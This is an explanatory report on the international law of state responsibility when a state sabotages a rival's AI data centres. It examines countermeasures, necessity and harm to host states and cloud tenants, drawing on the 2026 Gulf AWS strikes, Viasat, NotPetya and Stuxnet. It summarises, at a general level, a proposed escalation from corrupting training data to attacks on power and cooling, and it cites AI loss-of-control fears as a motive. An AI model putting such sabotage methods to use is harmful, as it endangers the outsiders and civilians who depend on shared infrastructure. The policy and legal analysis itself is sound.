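# Harm to third states and cloud customers when a state sabotages a rival's AI compute

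## Sabotage of AI compute and the law of state responsibility

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, which also house the power supply, cooling and network links that the chips need. Some strategists expect governments to sabotage a rival's data centres, by hacking or even bombing them, to stop an AI project that looks dangerous or likely to give the rival a decisive advantage.

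Such an attack can also harm people outside the dispute. Data centres often serve foreign companies, foreign governments and civilian services alongside an AI project, and some stand in a country that is not a party to the dispute. The attacker's obligations to these outsiders fall mainly under the law of state responsibility, the branch of international law that determines when a state has wronged another state, what can excuse the act, and how the state must repair the harm. Here, the acting state is the state that carries out the sabotage, the target state is the rival whose compute it attacks, and a third state is any other state.

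### Why a state might attack a rival's compute

Compute is an attractive target because AI progress depends heavily on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation of over 95% between the compute that goes into a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. Unlike algorithms and datasets, which anyone with access can copy, chips are physical objects housed in large buildings that satellites can spot.

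They think the motive for sabotage is survival. Superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could let one state develop weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear deterrent, for instance by revealing where their submarines are. If that state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, including that state. They worry especially about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, so a modest lead could become a lasting one.

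From this they predict that any state making a bid for dominance through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished, and that this expectation should deter the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but the analogy is loose because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM the sabotage comes before the target state has attacked anyone. That timing makes the sabotage harder to justify in law.

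*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalating series of acts that starts with spying. A state that has learned enough about a rival's project might pay or blackmail an insider to tamper with the training data, or send hackers to make the chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable enough that the developers might blame the poor results on bad luck. If covert sabotage isn't enough, the state might move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The next step is physical strikes on data centres, though the paper describes these as probably unnecessary. The most extreme acts are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against assets unrelated to AI.

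Many of these acts are imprecise. Cutting the cooling or the power tends to stop every machine that depends on it, whoever is using the machine. To limit the damage, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites for large data centres and favour inspections that would help a state tell a destabilising project from a facility that only runs consumer services. Inspections would help less where such a project and consumer services run in the same building.

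Hendrycks and Khoja defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that states will have reasons to sabotage each other's projects anyway and that clear warnings and inspections would make the situation more stable. Wildeford and Delaney criticize it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, citing unclear red lines and the danger of escalation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another critic, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. A single act of sabotage is enough to raise the legal questions, whoever is right about deterrence.

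### Obligations, breaches and excuses

States have obligations to each other mainly under treaties, which they choose to join, and under custom, which consists of general practices that states follow because they consider them legally required. For example, a state may have a treaty duty to protect foreign investments, and it has a customary duty not to use force against other states.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually known as the ILC Articles. They set out what happens when a state breaks an international obligation. The 59 articles have four parts. Part One covers wrongful acts and excuses for them, Part Two covers the duties that follow from a wrong, and Part Three covers how other states may respond, including by countermeasures. Part Four contains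 general provisions, including one that the Articles give way to more specific law where it exists.

In its general commentary on the ILC Articles, which appears in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), the Commission distinguishes "primary rules", which impose obligations, from "secondary rules", which govern the consequences of a breach. The ILC Articles concern the secondary rules, so they do not determine whether training a very powerful AI model is unlawful. That depends on whether a treaty or customary rule forbids it.

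Under Article 2, conduct is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's obligations. A state is responsible for its own agencies and armed forces, and also for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, so an acting state can't escape responsibility by hiring criminal hackers. The attribution rule can also favour the target state, because private companies run many of the largest AI projects and a company's conduct is not automatically the conduct of its government. The acting state would have to show that the government directed the project, or had a duty to restrain the company and failed to do so.

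Sometimes a state can depart from an obligation without committing a wrong. A circumstance precluding wrongfulness is a fact that has this effect, and the ILC Articles contain six:

- consent by the other state;
- self-defence;
- countermeasures;
- force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it impossible to perform the obligation;
- distress, where an official has no other reasonable way to save lives in his or her care;
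- necessity.

In its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, the Commission compares them to defences or excuses in domestic law. None of them can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states may not opt out of it, such as the prohibition of genocide.

Where no excuse applies, the state must stop the wrongful act and make full reparation for the injury. Restitution means restoring the earlier situation, perhaps by repairing machines or unlocking data. Compensation covers the financial damage that remains, including lost profits if the claimant can establish them. Satisfaction, such as an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach, is for injury that restitution and compensation cannot make good. If an excuse does apply, the act is not wrongful and the state has no duty of full reparation, although Article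 27 leaves open whether it must still compensate for material loss.

### What authority the ILC Articles have

The ILC Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001 and commended them to governments, without deciding whether to give them a more formal status. It commended them again in 2004, 2007 and 2010.

The articles get their authority mostly from their use by courts and tribunals, which apply them widely and treat much of their content as customary law. Customary law binds states without a treaty. In its 2012 collection, the United Nations counted 154 instances up to January 2010 in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies had referred to the articles or their commentaries. The second edition, *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2023), puts the count at 453 by January 2022. The earlier count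 excludes the parties' arguments and judges' separate opinions, and it includes a decision only where the court relied on an article or treated it as a reflection of existing law.

These totals are good evidence of support for the ILC Articles as a whole, but they don't show that every article has equal support. The Commission described its work as both "codification and progressive development", meaning that it partly restated existing law and partly tried to improve on it. Support for the articles on countermeasures is fairly strong. In *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico*, a 2007 investment case, the tribunal treated a position of the International Court of Justice as an authoritative statement of custom and found that position confirmed in Articles 22 and 49.

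### Countermeasures and necessity

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that an injured state takes to press the state that wronged it to stop the breach and make reparation. Suppose the target state breaks a treaty promise not to train AI models above a certain size. The ILC Articles would call it the responsible state. The acting state might respond by temporarily disabling the target state's chips, which it would otherwise have a duty to leave alone.

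Article 22 excuses such a response only if it meets further conditions in Articles 49 to 53. Its purpose must be to bring the responsible state back into compliance, and it must be proportionate to the injury. As far as possible, the acting state must choose a measure that allows it to resume performing its own obligation later. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights. It must first demand compliance, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases it may skip the announcement and the offer, but the text of Article 52 contains no such exception for the demand.

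Much of what Hendrycks and colleagues describe fits poorly with the conditions for lawful countermeasures. A missile strike is a use of force, which countermeasures may not involve. Burning out chips does permanent damage, while countermeasures should be reversible where possible. Covert sabotage is hard to reconcile with the duty to announce countermeasures. A temporary, reversible shutdown after a public demand has a better chance of meeting the conditions.

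The excuse is also provisional. The Commission explains in its commentary, in the United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act*, that the underlying obligation stays in force throughout. The countermeasure is lawful only while the conditions for it hold.

In *Necessity (as a defence)*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the plea of necessity as applying when a state can protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril only by violating international law. The ICRC warns against confusing this plea with military necessity, a separate concept in the law of armed conflict.

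Unlike a countermeasure, a plea of necessity does not require a prior wrong by the target state. If the target state's AI project broke no rule but was about to slip out of human control, the acting state could not take countermeasures, but it might still try to plead necessity. It could in principle raise the same plea against a third state that had done nothing wrong. The conditions are strict, though, and one of them rules out the plea if the act would seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights are at stake.

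### Third states and third-party countermeasures

"Third-party countermeasures" are countermeasures taken by a state that the original breach did not injure. For example, a government with no grievance of its own takes a third-party countermeasure if it joins in sabotaging a data centre to support the acting state. The term does not refer to harm done to third states, although it sounds as though it does. A third state whose tax office loses access to its records when the data centre shuts down is a victim of the sabotage.

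Lawyers disagree about whether international law permits uninjured states to help an injured state by taking countermeasures. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, notes that the ILC Articles expressly recognise the right of injured states to take countermeasures but are silent about other states. Article 54 preserves the right of some uninjured states to take "lawful measures", without settling whether these include countermeasures. The article *Third-Party Countermeasures* concludes that, although sanctions have grown, states have made little progress toward establishing such measures as customary law, citing the debate over confiscating Russian state assets. Harm to third states raises a separate problem, even when the acting state is itself the injured state and has an undisputed right to respond.

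### The assumption of a prior breach

To reach that problem, it helps to make the generous assumption that the target state has broken some obligation toward the acting state. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data behind China's AI development. They found it extremely unlikely that this development would amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack. They concluded that in most cases it would also not be a prohibited intervention, which requires coercion in matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, but they accept that most people do not yet see it as even a grave escalation, and they expect norms to change.

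The countermeasure argument fails if the target state has broken no obligation toward the acting state. The United Nations commentary volume on Article 22 gives the example of *Corn Products International v. Mexico* (2008), in which Mexico defended a tax as a countermeasure against the United States. The tribunal rejected the defence, in part because Mexico had not established that the United States had first broken international law. A future treaty limiting large training runs could create the obligation that seems to be missing today.

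Corn and Jensen also suggest that some carefully designed cyber sabotage might break no rule of international law, in which case the acting state would need no excuse. But they mainly had the corruption of training data in mind, and their argument is harder to extend to an attack that shuts down a data center full of other people's servers.

Even if the target state committed the first wrong, the acting state may have separate obligations toward the country where the data centre stands and toward governments whose systems run there. A countermeasure is excused only in relation to the state that committed the wrong, and these states committed none. Necessity can excuse breaches toward states that did no wrong, but the acting state must satisfy its conditions for each state whose rights it has broken. A plea that works against the target state may therefore fail against the others, and the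 acting state may have to compensate them.

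## Who shares a rival's data centres

A single act of sabotage can wrong several states, and how many depends largely on who else was using the machines. Cloud companies rent the same equipment to many customers, and the state carrying out the sabotage may not be able to find out who they are.

### How customers share a data centre

NIST's *Resource pooling*, a glossary entry from the US government's standards agency, describes how a cloud provider pools its machines to serve many customers and reassigns them as demand changes. This is usually called multi-tenancy, and each customer is a tenant. A tenant may be able to choose the country or even the data centre, but it generally doesn't know exactly where its work runs.

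Some tenants share a single machine. Software splits it into "virtual machines" that behave like separate computers, so a bank and a games company can use the same server without seeing each other's data. Customers that train large AI models usually take whole machines, but those machines share power, cooling and network links with other tenants' machines. They also depend on the operator's control software, which checks logins, assigns machines and starts jobs. If one of these shared systems fails, everything a tenant runs there can stop, even if its own chips are undamaged.

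Cloud companies design against this risk. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its network into regions and each region into availability zones. AWS's *Availability Zones* defines a zone as one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. The zones in a region can be up to about 100 km apart, so that a flood, fire or power cut should not hit two at once. A service that runs in several zones can survive the loss of one, but customers have to set this up themselves. AWS also doesn't automatically copy a customer's resources to another region.

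Zones protect customers well against accidents, which rarely strike two distant places on the same day, but less well against an attacker, who can hit several zones together. Drone strikes in March 2026 impaired two of the three AWS zones in the United Arab Emirates, and the usual backups failed, as the litigator Mahmoud Abuwasel recounts in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (2026).

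### Training a model and serving it to users

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, each handling part of the job and constantly exchanging results with the others so that they all update the same model. Developers therefore want a dense cluster with very fast internal links, as Jacobs explains in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. A developer may have such a cluster to itself for months. If part of it stops, the whole training run usually stops too, but the developer can restart from the last saved copy of the model.

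Serving a finished model to users, or "inference", is easier to spread across sites than training. Each request needs relatively few chips, so a company can divide the work among many sites, including general cloud regions where banks and shops run their software. Users notice an interruption to inference within seconds, while an interruption to training mostly delays a product that nobody is using yet.

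A state that fears a rival's next model has most reason to attack training, and it might harm few outsiders if the training runs on a dedicated cluster. Attacking a general cloud region would harm many more people and might barely slow the project.

A data centre can switch quickly between training AI models and serving customers. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 chips, to develop its Grok models. In May 2026 its parent company, SpaceX, leased the whole site to Anthropic, a direct competitor, which planned to use it mainly to run Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests that the site's mixture of chip types made it poorly suited to training Grok. A rival government working from old intelligence would still think of Colossus 1 as a training site for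 Grok, although most of the people who now depend on it use Claude.

### Which disruption stays with one tenant

An operator can cut off one tenant without affecting the others, for instance by suspending its account. Musk claimed this power when he announced the Anthropic deal, warning that he would remove Anthropic or any other client whose AI harmed humanity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic turns to Elon Musk-owned SpaceX for AI compute*. A foreign government would normally need the operator's cooperation or unauthorised access to do the same.

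Tampering with one project's data or software can also spare the data centre's other users if it works as planned, but malicious software sometimes spreads further than its makers intended. Most of the covert methods that Hendrycks and colleagues place early in their escalating series, such as corrupting training data, target a single project in this way.

Disruption to a shared service, such as power or control software, is much harder to confine to the target, and a physical strike can also destroy tenants' data. Some operators give each hall its own power and cooling, so a shutdown might affect only that hall, but outsiders rarely know whether a site is built this way.

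A state planning to sabotage a rival's data centre usually does not know who the tenants are, and may be unable to find out. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence institute, notes that the largest cloud companies do not publish client lists or say where they host each client's work, which can move between sites. It adds that most governments do not know in detail which of their own critical services depend on which data centres. Some victims may therefore not learn that they depend on the data centre until the service stops.

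### How much frontier compute is rented or abroad

Leading AI companies rent a great deal of their compute, often from each other. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* lists Anthropic's other arrangements as of May 2026:

- up to 5 gigawatts of capacity with Amazon;
- 5 gigawatts with Google and the chip designer Broadcom;
- $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud, in a deal that includes the chip maker Nvidia;
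- a $50 billion investment with the data centre company Fluidstack.

Google and SpaceX develop models that compete with Claude. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to the two companies.

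Colossus 1 is in the United States and its landlord and tenant are both American, so an attack there would involve few third states apart from those whose people use Claude. Chinese companies' arrangements in Southeast Asia are more international. US export controls stop Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips, but for several years did not stop them from renting the same chips in another country. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Drawing on that report, Jacobs explains that the two companies leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran.

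The largest known example is a planned cluster of about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, which Aolani Cloud would own and operate and which ByteDance intended to use for research and development. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* puts the value of the hardware at around $2.5 billion, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports Aolani's statement that its customers do not own the chips or have any claim over them. If a rival of China disabled this cluster, it would be interfering with Aolani's property in a country outside the dispute.

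Under a similar arrangement, Tencent will use 6,000 Nvidia chips in Indonesia through Nscale, a British company, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). The lease involves a Chinese tenant, a British operator, an American chip vendor and an Indonesian host.

American and Chinese companies use data centres in the same countries. Satariano and Wu reported in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (2026), a New York Times article published in Portuguese, that US and Chinese technology giants are both investing billions of dollars in Malaysian data centres.

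Newspapers learned of many of these leases from anonymous sources, and the companies disclose little, so the details may be wrong. But the overall scale seems large. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

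The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires suppliers to get a US licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold is low, equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence to keep serving those customers.

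Washington could also learn more from the rule about who uses these sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers companies that get compute through an intermediary, and that exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the United States carried out the sabotage, it might find it harder than other states to claim that it didn't know who the tenants were.

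Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) cites four people who say the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. If that continues, Chinese companies will have more of their AI compute in China, and sabotage of it will be less likely to happen on a third state's territory. Foreign customers may still use those data centres.

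The United States and its technology companies are also investing in data centres in the Gulf. Stargate UAE, a 5-gigawatt AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi, is a joint project of the UAE and the United States. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War*, an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, also lists Microsoft's $15.2 billion commitment in the UAE and Amazon's $5.3 billion pledge for data centres in Saudi Arabia. To get American chips, the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to phase out equipment from China's Huawei. Chips sent to the UAE now need a US licence unless only preapproved companies are involved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A country trying to slow American AI could therefore find some of its targets in the Gulf, alongside local banks and public services.

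It is also uncertain which data centres serve military users. Responsible Statecraft claims that the cloud that hosted Gulf banking also processed targeting data for the US military during the 2026 war with Iran. But *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds no public information to show whether the data centres that Iran attacked were contributing to military operations.

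### The outsiders and their losses

**The host state** is a third state when a rival's project rents compute abroad. It usually owns neither the building nor the chips, so most of the repair bill falls on someone else. It loses tax revenue and any local services that ran at the site, and it may lose future investment. RUSI points out that the Gulf states had worked hard to present themselves as neutral, peaceful places to invest, and that the drone strikes damaged this reputation. These losses are mostly indirect, but the interference happens on the host's territory, which can matter in law even if the host loses no money.

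**The foreign cloud operator** suffers the most direct commercial loss, because the sabotage disables machines that it owns or leases. It has to pay for repairs and loses rent. It may also have to refund its customers, even though a government caused the failure. Abuwasel expects courts in the region to require such refunds, based on a 2017 Dubai judgment about a charter flight that a war had stopped. He adds that ordinary property insurance often excludes acts of war.

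It isn't always obvious which state such an operator belongs to. Aolani runs servers in Malaysia, has investors from Singapore and has a holding company in the Cayman Islands.

**Foreign commercial customers** lose the service they rented and sometimes their data. Their loss is indirect, since it comes through their contract with the operator, but it can be larger than the operator's own. A bank with a modest cloud bill may be unable to process any payments while the service is down. The size of the loss depends largely on whether the customer kept a working copy elsewhere.

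Abuwasel found that many businesses affected by the Gulf strikes had no meaningful presence in the Middle East and hadn't known that their workloads ran there. A supplier may have chosen the location for them.

**Foreign governments that store data at the site** may lose access to records they need for public functions such as health care or tax collection. They would bear this loss directly, since the only company between them and their data is the operator that rents them the storage. There is little public evidence of how often governments keep data in another country's commercial data centres. The best-known example, Estonia's "data embassy" in Luxembourg, holds backup copies of important state records under a special agreement that is quite different from an ordinary cloud contract.

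Many governments require sensitive public data to be stored within their own borders. These rules reduce the number of foreign governments with data at any one site, but they make the host's own government more vulnerable to an attack on its data centres. When AWS advised customers to move their work out of the Gulf after the strikes, governments there found that their own laws prevented it, according to Responsible Statecraft.

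**Chip vendors** have the weakest claim to be victims. Once a vendor has sold its chips, the buyer bears the damage, and the vendor might even profit from replacement orders. Its likely loss is future business, if customers decide a site or region has become too risky. The budget changes at Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance show how quickly such orders can move, although export controls caused those changes. The vendor loses directly only if it still owns the chips or has a share in the data centre.

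### Civilians who depend on AI services

These companies and governments use the data centre to run services that other people use. A hospital may rely on an AI system to read scans, or a small business may use a chatbot to answer its customers. Many of these people live in the target state rather than in a third state, but they had no more say in the dispute than a customer abroad, and the acting state's human rights obligations may protect them.

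A target state's population can also include many foreigners. Responsible Statecraft reports that expatriate workers make up nine in ten Gulf residents, which is about right for the UAE and Qatar but much too high for Saudi Arabia. When banking apps failed in the Gulf in March 2026, many of the people who couldn't pay for a taxi were citizens of third states.

### An invented case

Suppose State B has broken an obligation owed to State A by pressing ahead with a powerful AI project. A responds with an operation that disables a large data-centre campus in B for ten days. Half the campus's chips are training B's national AI model, and the operator rents out the other half. The operation also disables a second site, in State F, where B's project rents compute.

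| State | Connection to the sites | Effect of the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| B (target state) | Hosts the campus and runs the AI project | Training stops at both sites |
| C | Home of a bank that runs its payments on the campus | The bank can't process those payments |
| D | Its health ministry keeps records on the campus | The ministry can't reach those records |
| E | Home of the company that operates the campus and of the chip vendor | The operator can't provide the service it sells; the vendor may lose later orders |
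| F | Hosts the second site | A foreign state shuts down a facility on its territory |

The bank is a private company, so C's government would have to decide whether to take up its complaint, whereas D's own ministry has lost access to its records. F differs from C and D because A acted on F's territory, regardless of who owned the machines.

Most of these facts resemble real arrangements. The site in F is similar to the clusters that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and Indonesia. A campus with this mix of tenants is also plausible. In November 2026 Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. An operator that complies and keeps its Chinese customers will also have other customers, though not necessarily in the same building. The health ministry is the least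 typical tenant, because many governments keep such records in their own countries.

We assume at first that the operation does not amount to a use of force and that both sites work again after the ten days. Both assumptions favour A, given the limits on countermeasures.

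## What past disruptions did to outsiders

There is no public record of a state sabotaging the training of a frontier AI model. The closest evidence comes from attacks and accidents that disrupted other shared systems. The harm to outsiders varied greatly. One attack wiped computers in dozens of countries, while another also spread widely but did almost no physical damage outside its target.

### The 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

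In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. Whether Iran's strikes on data centres were legal therefore depends largely on the law of war. One of AWS's three UAE zones failed at about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, after objects hit a data centre and started a fire, according to an AWS statement in MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). The next morning, AWS reported that a second zone had failed. Around the same time it lost one zone in Bahrain, a separate region.

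Some accounts date all of this to 1 March, while AWS's log for Bahrain starts on 2 March. Much of the difference is due to time zones. AWS's notices use US Pacific time, and it was still the evening of 1 March in that zone when the Bahrain errors began.

Sources also disagree about whether drones hit the Bahrain site. AWS's own notice, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), describes direct strikes on two facilities in the UAE and a strike "in close proximity" to one in Bahrain. Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Slips 2%* reports that two Bahrain data centres took direct hits. AWS is better placed to know, but even its account of the UAE strikes is open to question. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech report, says that an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider records a direct hit on one Dubai site and only an indirect hit on another.

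The same document suggests that the drones destroyed few computers. At the worst-hit Dubai site, 14 racks of servers were out of action and another five were affected, whereas a large data centre can hold thousands of racks. But the building suffered structural damage, its cooling failed, and water from the fire-fighting got inside. Most of the outage seems to have come from the loss of shared systems such as cooling. The UAE's third zone kept running, but some services there had trouble because they depended on the other two. The Free Press Journal reports that more than 109 services failed or slowed down across the UAE region.

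Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain facility because AWS runs US military work there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS declined to comment. A US Air Force contractor said that the military keeps its more sensitive cloud work in US-only facilities, but that some contractor data might have been affected. It is therefore unproven that the US military was harmed, although the harm to civilian customers is well documented.

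Those customers included Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, and the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan. The outage also affected technology companies that run their products on AWS. Snowflake, an American data company, warned in an incident notice (2026) that its customers in the region might be unable to sign in or run queries.

The evidence that damage to AWS data centres disrupted banks is weaker than many headlines implied. Emirates NBD, Emirates Islamic, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank all had outages, but it was unclear whether the AWS damage caused them, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a region-wide IT disruption without directly linking it to AWS, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s AWS Reports Outage After UAE Data Center Struck by ‘Objects’*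 (2026). Reuters reported a link for some banking operations, but cited only one unnamed source. The timing makes a link likely, but a government claiming compensation for its banks would need better proof.

### Further damage in Bahrain and permanent data loss

Bahrain then lost a second zone, which took the whole region offline. AWS dates this to April, but its customer Elastic, a search software company, had already logged a further disruption on 24 March in *Connectivity disruption for AWS Bahrain (me-south-1)* (2026). The database company MongoDB reported in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that its Bahrain workloads were "not operational" by 1 April. There may have been more than one incident, since Centrum.cz mentions drone activity on 24 March and a separate report of a fire on 1 April.

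AWS's early forecasts were far too optimistic. On 2 March it expected repairs in Bahrain to take "many hours", and later that day "at least a day". On 30 April it announced that restoring both regions would take several months, as Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported.

On 15 September AWS announced that it had permanently lost any data that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region or only in the first UAE zone to fail. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept running in March. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes AWS's notices for both regions. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters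 report in The Times of Israel.

Customers with a copy of their data elsewhere did much better. Careem moved to other AWS regions overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back, according to Centrum.cz. MongoDB expected customers who already ran in several regions to notice little or nothing, but it had no way to recover data that existed only in Bahrain. Many banks and healthcare providers face rules like those that stopped Gulf governments from moving their data abroad, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

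Most Bahrain customers moved out before the second zone failed, according to AWS. They had at least three weeks, and AWS repeatedly urged them to leave during that time. If Iran had disabled the whole region on the first day, many more might have lost data.

The total loss is unknown because AWS has not published how much data it lost or how many customers the data belonged to, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. AWS waived its March charges in the region, worth an estimated $150 million according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026), but that is a cost to Amazon and gives little indication of customers' losses.

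The host countries have kept most of their investment so far. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found in late October that construction had generally continued on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf, despite much higher insurance costs. But the developer Pure Data Centre Group paused its planned investments in the Middle East, and the UAE was considering spreading its planned Abu Dhabi AI campus across the country. EnterpriseAM warns that more attacks could change companies' minds.

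### Viasat, 2022

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. They belonged to customers of KA-SAT, an internet network owned by the American company Viasat. An Italian subsidiary of the French operator Eutelsat ran the part of the network that the attackers entered.

The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia that May. Britain believed the main target was the Ukrainian military, which used the network. It is unclear how much the attack achieved. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described a huge loss of communications but later said the military had mainly relied on other links.

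Most of the customers who lost service in the KA-SAT cyberattack were outside Ukraine. Viasat, in *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), counted several thousand in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. They included households in France and Germany with no connection to the conflict except their internet provider. The German manufacturer Enercon could no longer monitor or reset about 5,800 wind turbines remotely, though the turbines kept generating electricity.

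Viasat stabilised the network within days, but many customers stayed offline for weeks because their modems no longer worked. By the end of March, the company had shipped almost 30,000 replacements to distributors. Enercon reported in April that over 95% of its turbines were back online. There is no widely accepted estimate of the total cost.

Government and airline customers on the same satellite kept their connections during the attack because Viasat ran their services separately from the consumer network. Separation inside a shared system can therefore protect some tenants, as long as the attacker stays within one part of it.

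### NotPetya, 2017

NotPetya was malicious software that spread from Ukraine on 27 June 2017. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims had no real way to get their files back. The United States and Britain attributed it to the Russian military in February 2018, and the White House described it as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. Russia denied responsibility.

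Within Ukraine, NotPetya hit hospitals, power companies, airports and more than 20 banks, as Andy Greenberg recounts in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). It also reached multinational companies that did business there and spread through their internal networks to offices around the world. Some victims were Russian, including the state oil company Rosneft.

The Danish shipping company Maersk was among the companies NotPetya hit hardest. The attack disrupted 17 of its 76 port terminals, where lorries queued because staff couldn't tell what was in the containers. Maersk needed about ten days to rebuild its network of 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and it estimated its loss at up to $300 million. The quick recovery was partly luck. NotPetya had wiped almost every copy of the data that controlled access to the network, but one survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the local office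 offline before the attack.

Other companies lost more. Greenberg puts the cost at about $870 million for the American drug maker Merck and $400 million for FedEx, through its European subsidiary TNT Express. He also reports the best-known figure for the attack's total damage, a rough White House estimate of more than $10 billion. Tom Bossert, formerly the President's homeland security adviser, confirmed that estimate.

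NotPetya also hurt companies it never infected. *Pirates without Borders*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, compares customers of the infected companies with similar firms that had other suppliers. It estimates that these customers lost about $7.3 billion in profits, roughly four times the losses the infected companies reported. Customers with few alternative suppliers did worst. If sabotage of a data centre followed the same pattern, most of the harm would fall on its tenants' customers, and a count of the tenants' own losses would miss it.

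### Stuxnet, 2010

Stuxnet was a computer worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, and security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

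The Stuxnet worm spread far beyond Natanz. The security company Symantec estimated in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that it had infected about 100,000 computers by late September 2010, around 40% of them outside Iran. Indonesia and India had the most infections after Iran. Almost none of the infected computers caused physical damage, because Stuxnet interfered only with industrial equipment arranged like that at Natanz, but their owners still had to find and remove the worm.

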